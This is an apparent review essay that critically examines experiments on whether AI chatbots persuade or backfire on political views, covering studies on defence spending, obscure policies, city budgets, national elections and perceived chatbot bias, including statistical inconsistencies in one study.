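The choice of frame also weakens the claim about mismatched values. Wise and colleagues treat conservatives who faced the decrease chatbot as misaligned with it, but it was prompted to appeal to fiscal conservatism, a value many conservatives hold. These participants mostly disagreed with the chatbot's side, while its value frame was, if anything, a match. Someone who hoped to persuade conservatives through moral reframing would choose much the same approach. If the chatbot had repelled these participants, that would have been weak evidence that clashing values repel people. Wise and colleagues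 themselves suggest that future studies measure values directly.

### Figures that do not agree

Wise and colleagues report some details of their study inconsistently. They name the model as GPT-4 Turbo in one place and GPT-4o in another. The group sizes in their main analysis add up to 338, not the stated 336, and the degrees of freedom in the main statistical test, which depend on the number of participants, also correspond to 338. These may be slips that hardly affect the results.

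A more serious contradiction concerns the 46 liberals who talked to the decrease chatbot. In the account of the conversations, 39 lowered their rating and the other 7 kept a high one. In the breakdown by political group, 16 (about a third) lowered it, 25 left it unchanged and 5 raised it. The count of 39 may include people who agreed with the chatbot in conversation without changing their rating.

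The backfire claim depends on the breakdown by political group, which conflicts with the statistics for whole groups. In the breakdown, 24 people in the neutral group raised their rating and 17 lowered it, yet the group's average fell by 0.252 points. Each of the 24 must have gone up by at least one point, so the 17 would have had to drop by more than three points each, on average, to lower the mean that much. Such large drops would give a standard deviation of at least 1.26, but the reported figure is 1.135.

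The decrease group has a similar problem. Wise and colleagues tested its change with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the people whose ratings changed, from smallest change to largest, and adds up the ranks of those who moved in one direction. They report a total of 130, but in the breakdown, 20 people raised their rating and 32 lowered it. The ranks of any 20 people add up to at least 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210, so a total of 130 can come from at most 15 people. If the test is right, at least 5 of the 20 people who supposedly moved away from the decrease chatbot did not.

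### Counting backfire against the neutral chatbot

Even taken at face value, the breakdown doesn't show backfire. The table compares people who talked to a steered chatbot with people of the same political group who talked to the neutral one. "Towards" and "away" refer to the steered chatbot's side. Match and mismatch are based only on liberals usually favouring lower defence spending and conservatives higher.

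| Group and steered chatbot | Towards, steered | Towards, neutral | Away, steered | Away, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, decrease (match) | 16 of 46 | 9 of 68 | 5 of 46 | 9 of 68 |
| Conservatives, increase (match) | 16 of 33 | 9 of 35 | 4 of 33 | 6 of 35 |
| Conservatives, decrease (mismatch) | 8 of 35 | 6 of 35 | 12 of 35 | 9 of 35 |
| Liberals, increase (mismatch) | 23 of 62 | 9 of 68 | 7 of 62 | 9 of 68 |

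The best evidence for backfire is that 12 conservatives raised their rating after the decrease chatbot argued for cuts, but 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot raised theirs too. The share who raised their rating was about 9 percentage points higher with the decrease chatbot, with a confidence interval from roughly −13 to +30. An experiment would need about 440 conservatives per chatbot to detect a difference of this size reliably. Eight conservatives also lowered their rating with the decrease chatbot, compared with six with the neutral one, so the balance between raising and lowering was almost the same for both chatbots.

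The chatbot may not have backfired with some of the 12. Wise and colleagues write that eight of them "selected a lower spending preference" while wanting more money for technology, healthcare or infrastructure. It is hard to see how these eight could also have raised their rating. Another of the 12 raised their rating after the chatbot suggested that military savings could help with border security, and replied that this would free up money to deal with illegal immigration. This person seems to have accepted the chatbot's argument and then recorded a wish for tighter borders as support for defence.

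Liberals who talked to the increase chatbot, the larger mismatched group, moved towards it. About 37 per cent raised their rating, compared with 13 per cent of liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot, a gap of 24 points (interval about 9 to 38). In the increase group, 11 per cent lowered their rating, slightly fewer than the 13 per cent in the neutral group.

Wise and colleagues nevertheless report that the chatbot backfired with 32 of these 62 liberals. Exactly 32 liberals in this group kept the same rating, and they describe the 32 as people who argued fiercely with the chatbot and did not change their position, which is resistance rather than backfire. If an unchanged rating counted as backfire, the neutral chatbot would have backfired more often, because 50 of its 68 liberals also kept the same rating.

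The researchers also applied the label "backfire" inconsistently. They recorded no backfire among people who talked to the neutral chatbot, including the nine conservatives who raised their rating. But they presented one conservative from that group as an example of backfire, because that person's worry about border security had become a general call for stronger defence. The neutral group is useful as a control only if the researchers count the same movement in the same way in every group.

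Across both mismatched groups, 20 per cent of people moved away from the steered chatbot's side, compared with 17 per cent of similar people in the neutral group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Meanwhile, 32 per cent moved towards the chatbot's side, compared with 15 per cent in the neutral group. This gap is harder to attribute to chance, with an interval from about 6 to 29 points.

It is less clear whether the mismatch weakened persuasion. The increase chatbot added 23 points to the share of conservatives who raised their rating, almost the same as the 24 points among liberals. The decrease chatbot added 22 points to the share of liberals who lowered theirs but only 6 among conservatives. The 16-point difference has an interval from about −9 to +40, so the decrease chatbot may have been less persuasive to conservatives, or the difference may be due to chance. Wise and colleagues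 do not report a test of whether the chatbots' effects differed between political groups.

Guess and Coppock suggest another way to look for hidden backfire. If a message attracts some people and repels others, their answers should spread out more than those in the control group. In the defence experiment, the changes in people's answers had almost the same standard deviation with all three chatbots, and the lowest was for the increase chatbot, which supposedly repelled half of the liberals. A similar spread does not rule out that a few people moved away because of what a chatbot argued.

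### Hardened reasons and the end of the scale

Wise and colleagues' argument doesn't depend only on the ratings. They also compared the reasons people wrote before and after the conversation, assigning them to 14 values such as security, efficiency and patriotism. They called it reinforcement when the same values persisted or grew stronger, and entrenchment or backfire only when values opposed to the chatbot's argument hardened. Someone may keep a rating of 3 but come away with better reasons for it and more confidence in those reasons. The rating would not show this change, which might make the person harder to persuade next time.

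Wise and colleagues' most persuasive example is a moderate who first called more defence "a good thing" and, after hearing the case for more spending, wrote that the money could do more good elsewhere. Other examples are weaker. A conservative first wrote that spending should rise because the world is unsafe, and later that defence was a huge necessity. They read this as a deeper commitment, but the conservative wrote less the second time and no longer asked for an increase. A liberal who shouted in capital letters at the chatbot arguing for more spending wrote afterwards that the discussion had "crystalized" an existing view, which included support for limited investment in new military technology.

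People often restate a view more clearly after discussing it with anyone. Researchers could therefore attribute the hardening to the chatbot's opposition only if coders who did not know which chatbot each person had met found more of it than in the neutral group. Wise and colleagues don't describe blind coding or report how well coders agreed. They also report 36 cases of entrenchment among liberals overall, but 32 with the increase chatbot and 11 with the decrease chatbot, which add up to 43.

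They also point out that the scale has a floor. Of the 62 liberals who talked to the increase chatbot, 46 began at 3 or below, and anyone who began at 1 could not go lower. The ratings may therefore understate backfire among liberals, by an amount that depends on how many began at exactly 1, which the paper does not report. People who began at 2 or 3 could still go lower, and liberals in the neutral group faced the same floor. The liberal who shouted at the chatbot began at 5 and so also had room to go lower.

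Two other features of the design could have hidden backfire. The first is asking for ratings beforehand, because people who have just given a number tend to stay close to it. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) did not ask for such ratings in *When Corrections Fail* for this reason. The second is requiring six exchanges, which may have removed the angriest people. More than a third of those recruited are missing from the analysis, and Wise and colleagues do not report how many were lost for each chatbot. One conservative swore repeatedly at the decrease chatbot but stayed to the end, and others may have left.

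But anger also occurred without a mismatch. Some conservatives called the neutral chatbot names, which Wise and colleagues attribute to its refusal to take their side. These are good reasons to test for backfire again with a finer scale and a record of who leaves, but they are not evidence that it happened. Wise and colleagues call their study exploratory and invite others to replicate it.

### Earlier research on backfire

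Guess and Coppock trace the idea that persuasion can backfire to Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, who in 1944 described "boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard. The idea became widely known through the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler, who tested whether news reports could correct false political beliefs.

Students at a Catholic university in the Midwest read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some of them, chosen at random, also read a correction. In autumn 2005, 130 students read a speech by President Bush that could be taken to imply that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. The correction described an official report that found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 32 per cent of those who read no correction agreed that Iraq had the weapons, compared with 64 per cent of those who read one. The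 correction apparently doubled the share who held the false belief, but there were only 33 conservatives, so if the two conditions were about equal in size, the difference amounts to around five people.

Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test with simpler wording in a second round with 197 students in spring 2006. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. They suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives, or that the new wording left less room for argument. In the same round, a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue raised agreement with that claim among 60 conservatives from 36 to 67 per cent. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research left liberals' beliefs largely unchanged.

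Their explanation for backfire resembles the one Wise and colleagues give. People who argue hard against an unwelcome message think of more points in favour of their own side, and may end up with a more extreme view than before. Distrust of the source does not easily explain the results, since people who distrusted the news could have ignored the correction. Labelling the article as from the New York Times or Fox News also made no detectable difference.

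Larger studies mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In an early version of the best-known study, reported by Poynter (2016), the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics and detected backfire on only one, the Iraqi weapons. They eventually tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, choosing polarised subjects where backfire seemed most likely, and concluded that no correction had triggered it. Two experiments in *Processing political misinformation* also found no backfire, since people's belief in false claims stayed below its original level after an explanation.

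Nyhan came to agree with the critics. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) counted backfire in two of the five original experiments, including one that the 2010 paper had mentioned only in a footnote, and judged it "extremely rare in practice". He argued that false beliefs survive because corrections wear off or never reach the people who hold them, while politicians keep repeating the claims. After Barack Obama published his birth certificate in April 2011, for example, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Someone who compared only the levels before publication and in 2012 might conclude that people had ignored the evidence.

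Measurement error may explain many of the reported backfire effects. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked people on Prolific to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, and to rate them again three weeks later. Some read a correction after their first ratings. Across two experiments with 388 and 532 people, no claim gained more belief among those who read the correction than among those who didn't.

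Some individual ratings still rose after a correction, most often for claims that people rated inconsistently even without one. The correlations between a claim's reliability, meaning how consistently people rated it, and its rate of apparent backfire were −0.61 and −0.73. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found no link between backfire and how important people considered a claim or how strongly they believed it. Backfire should have been more common for important or strongly believed claims if it came from a threat to people's worldview.

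They had reviewed 31 studies and found that 81 per cent of reported backfire effects came from single questions, although these made up only half of the measures. The backfire effects attributed to threatened worldviews had all appeared in analyses of subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones. The result for conservatives in the defence experiment fits this pattern closely, because it comes from a subgroup of 35 people who answered a single question. In the neutral group, about a third of participants changed their rating although nobody had argued with them, so we should expect considerable movement in both directions with any chatbot.

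### Whether a clash of values is different

Wise and colleagues accept that corrections rarely backfire, but argue that people resisted their chatbots because the conversation threatened something those people valued. The chatbots did not tell people they were wrong about a fact, so the researchers argue that most studies that found no backfire have little bearing on their result.

The distinction is reasonable. Someone who learns an unwelcome fact can accept it and keep their politics by reinterpreting it. People often do this in the research Nyhan reviews, for instance by changing whom they blame. It is harder to accept that schools matter more than security and still want the money to go to the army. There are also older reports of frames backfiring. Nyhan and Reifler cite an experiment in which Republicans who read that neighbourhood conditions cause diabetes supported public health measures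 less than a control group did. Guess and Coppock mention similar results for messages about climate change.

Guess and Coppock's own experiments test the reply most closely, because they measured support for policies as well as factual beliefs. The experiments covered gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, on which people disagree about values as much as facts. For gun control, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, when feelings were strong. Participants saw graphs suggesting that gun laws reduce deaths and assaults, graphs suggesting the opposite, or no graphs. Those who changed their views generally moved in the direction of the evidence, even when it contradicted their earlier views.

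An *Errata* note gives corrected figures for the other two experiments, which show how opponents reacted. In the minimum wage experiment, with 1,169 people, information in favour of a rise moved opponents 0.77 points towards supporting it and supporters 0.35 points. Information against a rise reduced support among supporters by 0.48 points. In the death penalty experiment, with 686 people, replacing two pieces of evidence against capital punishment with two in favour raised support among its supporters by 0.68 points. Opponents moved 0.23 points in the same direction, but the estimates behind that figure were too small to distinguish from zero. These opponents resisted the evidence for the death penalty but did not become more opposed to it.

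These results make it unlikely that people generally recoil from opposing arguments, even on moral questions, but they do not fully answer Wise and colleagues. Guess and Coppock's participants read about evidence, such as the effect of gun laws on deaths. Nobody told them that they cared about the wrong things, and they did not have to defend their views in a conversation, where Nyhan and Reifler's explanation would predict more counter-arguing. A chatbot that openly attacked people's priorities might still repel some of them. The decrease and increase chatbots were a poor test of this because they mostly discussed waste, jobs and competing public services, and tried to appear sympathetic to the user's values. Wise and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased chatbots drew people towards the bias even when it ran against their party.

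## Do partisans move towards a chatbot that argues for the other side?

In experiments on little-known policies, a city budget and three national elections, people usually moved towards a chatbot that argued against their own party's position. It is much harder to establish that opponents are easier to persuade than supporters, as some accounts of this research suggest, because supporters already agree with the chatbot and have little room left on the scale to agree more.

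### Little-known policies

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats on Prolific for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* and randomly assigned each to a liberal, a conservative or a neutral chatbot. All three ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated. The researchers biased the chatbots by adding a hidden instruction before each message, and reinforced the bias with topic-specific instructions. To check that this worked, they gave each version the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on economic and social views. The neutral version refused to take a stance on 76 per cent of the questions, the conservative version on 6 per cent and the liberal version on none. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it might be biased.

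In the first of two tasks, participants rated two obscure policies on a seven-point scale, asked the chatbot about them, and rated them again. One was a policy that conservatives usually support, either covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve) or acting alone in foreign affairs. The other was a policy that liberals usually support, either multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against wildlife trafficking). Participants had to send at least three messages and sent five on average.

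The table shows how far people moved towards their chatbot's side compared with members of the same party who talked to the neutral chatbot. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Policy usually supported by | Participants | Opposing chatbot | Agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | 0.98* | 0.85* |
| Conservatives | Republicans | 0.79* | 0.19 |
| Liberals | Democrats | 1.44* | −0.01 |
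| Liberals | Republicans | −0.20 | 1.42* |

These figures are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that fall into ordered steps. A coefficient of 0.98 means the odds of moving at least a given distance towards the chatbot's side were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral chatbot (e^0.98 = 2.7). Dividing a coefficient by 1.81 gives the approximate effect in standard deviations, here 0.54.

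The opposing chatbot moved people in three of the four rows. The exception is Republicans who heard the liberal case for a liberal policy, but they may not have resisted the argument. The neutral chatbot unexpectedly made both parties more liberal on these policies, which left little room for the liberal chatbot to have a larger effect. Fisher and colleagues also suspect a ceiling effect among Republicans who heard the conservative case for a conservative policy, since many already agreed with the policy.

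The paper reports in its discussion that people shifted even more when the chatbot shared their politics. Its table does not support this, since the average coefficient is 0.75 for opposing chatbots and 0.61 for agreeing ones. With about 50 people from each party per chatbot, the estimates are also too imprecise to show which effect is larger. Even the gap between Democrats (0.98) and Republicans (0.19) who heard the same conservative case could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11).

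People are probably easier to move on obscure topics. About 81 per cent of participants' opening questions asked what the policy was. Someone who has never heard of covenant marriage has no counter-arguments ready and does not know where their party stands, so most of what they know comes from the chatbot's description. Their first rating is close to a guess, so they have little reason to stick to it. Fisher and colleagues found the same results among people who said they knew nothing about the topic beforehand, which suggests that the chatbots were often forming opinions rather than changing them. Participants whose party differed from the chatbot's also may not have disagreed with it, because a Democrat who has never heard of a conservative policy has not yet rejected it.

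### Dividing a city budget

The second task used more familiar issues. Participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. The chatbot commented on their first budget, and they discussed it with the chatbot before submitting a final version.

A mayor with a fixed budget can give one service more money only by giving another less. Having to decide which matters more makes the task closer to a real value-laden decision than an opinion scale, on which people can approve of everything. In the defence-spending experiment, which used such a scale, people changed only their rating for defence. Budget results are also easier to interpret than a point on a seven-point scale.

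The shares of the budget changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Each group moved about $8.40 of every $100 from the services its own party tends to favour to those the other party favours. This is the change from the first budget to the last, and people who talked to the neutral chatbot may have changed their budgets too. Compared with the neutral group, only four of the eight changes in the table were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, while all eight were significant among people whose chatbot shared their politics.

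This is puzzling because Fisher and colleagues report that people's budgets changed most between first and last versions when the chatbot opposed their views. The neutral chatbot may have nudged people towards an even split. For a Democrat who began by giving most of the money to schools, an even split means less for education and more for veterans, which is also what the conservative chatbot argued for. The change between budgets would then overstate the effect of an opposing chatbot and understate the effect of an agreeing one. Fisher and colleagues analysed the two parties separately, and counting significant results does not show whether opposing or agreeing chatbots had the larger effect.

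The study was also limited because the money was imaginary and the researchers measured only immediate effects. Forty-eight per cent of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, and some of them may have taken advice from an apparent expert without changing their view of what a city owes its residents.

### Noticing the bias and knowing about AI

Among people who talked to a biased chatbot, 54 per cent in each party said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that these people moved less towards the chatbot's side than those who did not notice the bias. But only about 50 people per party noticed it, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Those who noticed may also have differed in other ways, such as how closely they read. The result does not show whether a warning before the conversation would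 reduce the chatbot's influence.

In the same study, 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans said they knew more about AI than the general population. The researchers report that this knowledge weakened the chatbots' influence, and recommend AI education as a defence. The evidence for this effect is thin. One result was clear, among Democrats discussing conservative policies (p = 0.01), and two of the budget results were borderline. People also rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly may differ from the rest in age, education or confidence, which could explain the results.

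The analysis Fisher and colleagues describe also doesn't show that knowledge of AI protects people from a chatbot's bias. They added AI knowledge to their model as a control variable, which shows whether knowledgeable Democrats moved in a more liberal direction overall, whichever chatbot they had. That movement would look like resistance with the conservative chatbot, but with the liberal chatbot it would mean moving further towards the bias. The researchers would need to test whether each chatbot's effect was smaller among people with AI knowledge.

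### Three national elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences between well-known candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 American election, they asked 2,306 people to rate their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Each conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes, and covered either policy or the candidates' personal qualities. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and rely on facts.

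They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki). Some of these chatbots had extra restrictions, such as a ban on using facts. The table gives results for the standard version, but the numbers of people cover all versions. The gap is the difference in final preference between people whose chatbot argued for one candidate and people whose chatbot argued for the other.

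| Election | People | Gap between the chatbots, in points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The two chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so each one's average effect is only about half of the gap. That average also combines supporters and opponents of the chatbot's candidate, who moved by different amounts. Waldron's (2026) Cornell University account, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, although Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* puts this figure at more than two. In Canada and Poland, opponents moved by about 10 points. Nature Asia's *Artificial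 intelligence* (2025) reports that people who already preferred the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more favourable.

Some people also changed how they said they would vote. In the United States, the share who would choose Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher with the pro-Harris chatbot than with the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the equivalent gap for Carney was 8.4 points.

The researchers told the American chatbots to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opponents from voting. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. Opponents' likelihood did not detectably change, although the chatbots made them like their own candidate a little less.

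It is unclear why the American effects were so much smaller. In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee noted that people often assume opinions of Trump are nearly impossible to change. Another suggested that the countries' levels of polarisation or numbers of parties might matter. The experiments also differed in their dates and AI models, so comparing the countries cannot establish the cause.

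### Whether the change lasted

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84 per cent replied. The researchers estimate that about a third of the original shift in preference remained, or a quarter if everyone who did not reply had returned to their first answer.

This estimate depends on whether the people who shifted most during the conversation were also furthest from their starting point a month later. Careless answers can produce the same pattern. For example, a voter whose real preference is 90 might mark 84 by mistake at the start, then mark 90 after the conversation and again a month later. They would appear to have shifted by six points and kept the whole change, although the chatbot had no effect. Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but that does not solve the problem, because the error is in the first answer.

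A safer comparison is between the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up, when the gap between them was about a quarter of its original size, or less than one point, and too small to distinguish from zero. The share who would vote for Harris was still 3 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, but the share who would vote for Trump was the same in both groups. Some of the effect may have lasted, but the experiment was too small to show how much.

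### How accurate each side was

Lin and colleagues had another AI model score the chatbots' claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate ones. Waldron reports that the researchers validated the scoring model against professional fact-checkers, and that politically balanced groups of ordinary people found the same difference.

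Some passages scored low because they were one-sided, not because they were false. A passage praising Harris's transparency and another praising Trump's integrity both scored 0, largely because the scoring model rated them as biased. A passage about Trump's education policy lost marks partly for leaving out the drawbacks. Other passages contained clear factual errors, such as the claim that Harris supported Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan she had dropped by 2024. The accuracy gap between the two sides may therefore reflect both false claims and selective ones.

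The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one, and it moved Harris supporters less than the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters. This is only weak evidence that inaccuracy doesn't make chatbots more persuasive, because the two chatbots were trying to persuade different people.

### Room to move

Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, that the chatbots were better at persuading opponents than at mobilising supporters. The scale could produce much of this difference, so it may not mean that opponents are more open to persuasion.

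In an invented example, a chatbot argues for a candidate whom people rate from 0 to 100. Supporters start at 90 on average and opponents at 10. A control group has no political conversation, and its answers drift slightly towards the middle because of regression to the mean.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Average before | 90 | 10 |
| Average after, control group | 88 | 12 |
| Average after, chatbot group | 91 | 20 |
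| Change in the chatbot group | +1 | +10 |
| Effect compared with control | +3 | +8 |
| Effect as a share of the room left | 3 of 12, or 25% | 8 of 88, or 9% |

Opponents moved ten times as far as supporters if we look only at the change in the chatbot group, but less than three times as far if we compare that change with the control group's. Supporters moved further than opponents as a share of the distance left to the top of the scale. The right measure depends on the purpose. A campaign that wants votes may care most about the number of points, but we can't tell from points which group was more receptive to the arguments.

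What the table does show is that opponents moved towards the chatbot, and the supporters' lack of room does not affect that conclusion.

The American election experiment shows a ceiling effect. More than half of the participants had already said they were 100 per cent likely to vote, or close to it. Among Trump supporters who had given a lower figure, the likelihood of voting was 4.0 points higher with the pro-Trump chatbot than with the pro-Harris one. Among those already at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters, the corresponding figures were 5.2 and 0.5.

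Drift towards the middle is also a problem for the election experiments, because everyone talked to a partisan chatbot, so there was no neutral group for comparison. The gaps between the two chatbots' results are reliable, since drift affects both groups equally. The separate figures for opponents and supporters are less reliable because they compare people's answers before and after the conversation. Drift would exaggerate the movement of opponents and hide some of the movement of supporters.

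In an odd result from Poland, Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival after talking to a pro-Nawrocki chatbot that was not allowed to use facts. Lin and colleagues attribute this shift to the chatbot. But people near the end of the scale could have drifted that far anyway, and we can't tell without a control group.

However, in the control group of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with chatbots, people with extreme first answers were just as extreme when asked again. The study also found that chatbots that weren't told to persuade could shift opinions, including those of some people who initially disagreed.

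### Whether strong views reduce the effect

Wise and colleagues suggest that people with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. Lin and colleagues tested a similar idea in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise some psychedelic drugs. They divided 501 people by their initial support for the measure. Strong opponents and strong supporters either talked to a chatbot that argued against their view or joined a control group. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that argued for or against the measure.

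| Initial view | People | Comparison | Difference in points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 99 | Case for legalisation compared with control | 14.8 towards yes | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| Strongly in favour | 209 | Case against legalisation compared with control | 5.6 towards no | 2.3 to 8.9 |
| Neither | 193 | Case for compared with case against | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

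If the two chatbots were equally effective among people without a strong view, each moved them by about 11 points. Strong supporters of legalisation moved about half as far towards the chatbot that argued against it, while strong opponents moved at least as far towards the one that argued for it. On average, neither group moved away from the chatbot's position. The difference between the two groups is at the edge of what chance could produce, and opponents may have moved further because the case for legalisation was better or less familiar.

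These results do not isolate the effect of conviction, because people with extreme views also have the most room to move towards the other side. A voter at 3 can rise by 97 points, while a voter at 50 can rise by only 50. If conviction makes people harder to persuade, this extra room could hide the effect. People can also hold extreme views without holding them firmly. Someone may strongly oppose legal psychedelics without having thought much about them, and change their mind when they hear a good argument. Researchers can separate how extreme a view is from how firmly it is held by also asking people how certain they are or how much the issue matters to them.

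Other evidence from the election experiments suggests that political commitment does weaken persuasion without preventing it. In their reply to the referees, Lin and colleagues report that the chatbots had a smaller but still detectable effect on people who were more involved in politics. This analysis was exploratory, and involvement is only a rough sign of commitment, since a person can follow politics closely and still be undecided about a candidate.

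Immigration is a harder test than psychedelics, because the parties have fought over it for decades. Chen and colleagues tested four chatbots from late 2025 on 6,157 people. Some discussed whether immigrants who are in the country illegally should get the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and others discussed a $15 minimum wage. Each chatbot argued against the participant's initial view, and a placebo group had no political conversation.

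Across the two issues, the chatbots moved 17 to 26 per cent of opponents towards the liberal position, beyond the change in the placebo group. The effect was smaller among supporters, who heard the conservative case, at 8 to 12 percentage points. Chatbots may argue better for liberal policies, or conservatives may be easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues add that the conservatives who join Prolific may be unusual, or that the result may be specific to these two issues. They could not separate these explanations, because people's initial views determined which case they heard.

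The study shows that people can switch sides on a divisive issue after one conversation, but it does not show whether the most committed people do. Participants had to choose a side at the start, with no neutral option, so the opponents included people who only leaned against the policy and could switch after a small change of mind. The reported effects do not separate these people from those with strong views.

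Not all experiments find that partisans move as readily towards the other side as towards their own. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when the model argued against their party.

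## Does it matter which side people think the chatbot is on?

It does matter, though the effect is moderate. Americans who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party moved about a quarter less towards its arguments than those who read nothing. That result concerns factual mistakes about economics, so it may not apply to questions of value. Telling people that they are talking to a machine usually has little effect on how much it persuades them. Telling them that it may be trying to persuade them has cut the shift in their political views by about half, but such a warning may also make people resist accurate arguments.

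### What a chatbot argues and whom it speaks for

A chatbot that argues for a higher minimum wage takes a position that most Democrats share, but users may still regard it as neutral. Most persuasion experiments do not establish which side, if any, users think the chatbot is on. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers, all arguing for British policies. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI model, but the experiment did not present the models as speaking for any party. Participants in the election experiments may have seen even the chatbots that campaigned for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris as machines doing a job rather than as Republicans or Democrats.

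Researchers can give a chatbot a political identity by telling people about it beforehand or by making it speak as a partisan. The system prompt in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* told the chatbot that it was an American consumer who identified as a Democrat or a Republican, and to answer questions honestly from that perspective. The researchers later revised the prompt to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human.

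### A chatbot said to favour the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison varied what people knew about the chatbot but kept its instructions the same. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans on Prolific who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Each person discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. DiGiuseppe and Robison used the system prompt to instruct ChatGPT to persuade participants of the consensus view among academic economists without making anything up.

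Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them, and are best treated as helpful tools. A third group read a light message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A fourth group read a strong message, which added details about Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT. Because Altman has given money to both sides, the researchers didn't have to invent anything. Republicans read about a $200,000 donation to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read about a $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a real photograph of Altman beside a politician they probably disliked.

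Participants rated their agreement with the misconception from 0 to 4. The figure for the general message comes from the February preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement | Persuasion lost, in points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | | |
| AI can be biased | about −1.17 | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.20 |
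| Biased against your party, light | −0.93 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Biased against your party, strong | −0.86 | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.51 |

The strong message reduced the shift by 28 per cent, and the light one by 23 per cent. The strong message also made complete reversals rarer. Among people who had firmly agreed with a misconception, 34.4 per cent dropped it entirely when they had read nothing about bias, compared with 22.1 per cent after the strong message, a difference of about one person in eight.

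The percentages probably understate the share of persuasion that the messages prevented. Everyone in the experiment began by agreeing with a misconception, so part of the change was probably regression to the mean. If that accounts for 0.2 points in every group, the strong message cut persuasion from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34 per cent. The reduction of 0.34 points is the same with or without this adjustment.

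The chatbot was less persuasive to people who had just seen Altman pictured with an opponent, but they still moved 72 per cent as far towards the economists' view as people who had seen no picture.

The messages also seem to have worked whether or not the misconception fitted the person's party. For example, a Republican who supports rent control heard ChatGPT, which supposedly favoured Democrats, make a case that many Republicans would make. This suggests that people were reacting to ChatGPT's supposed party leaning as well as to the side it argued for. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no clear difference between the parties, or between strong and weak partisans, but these subgroups were too small to rule one out.

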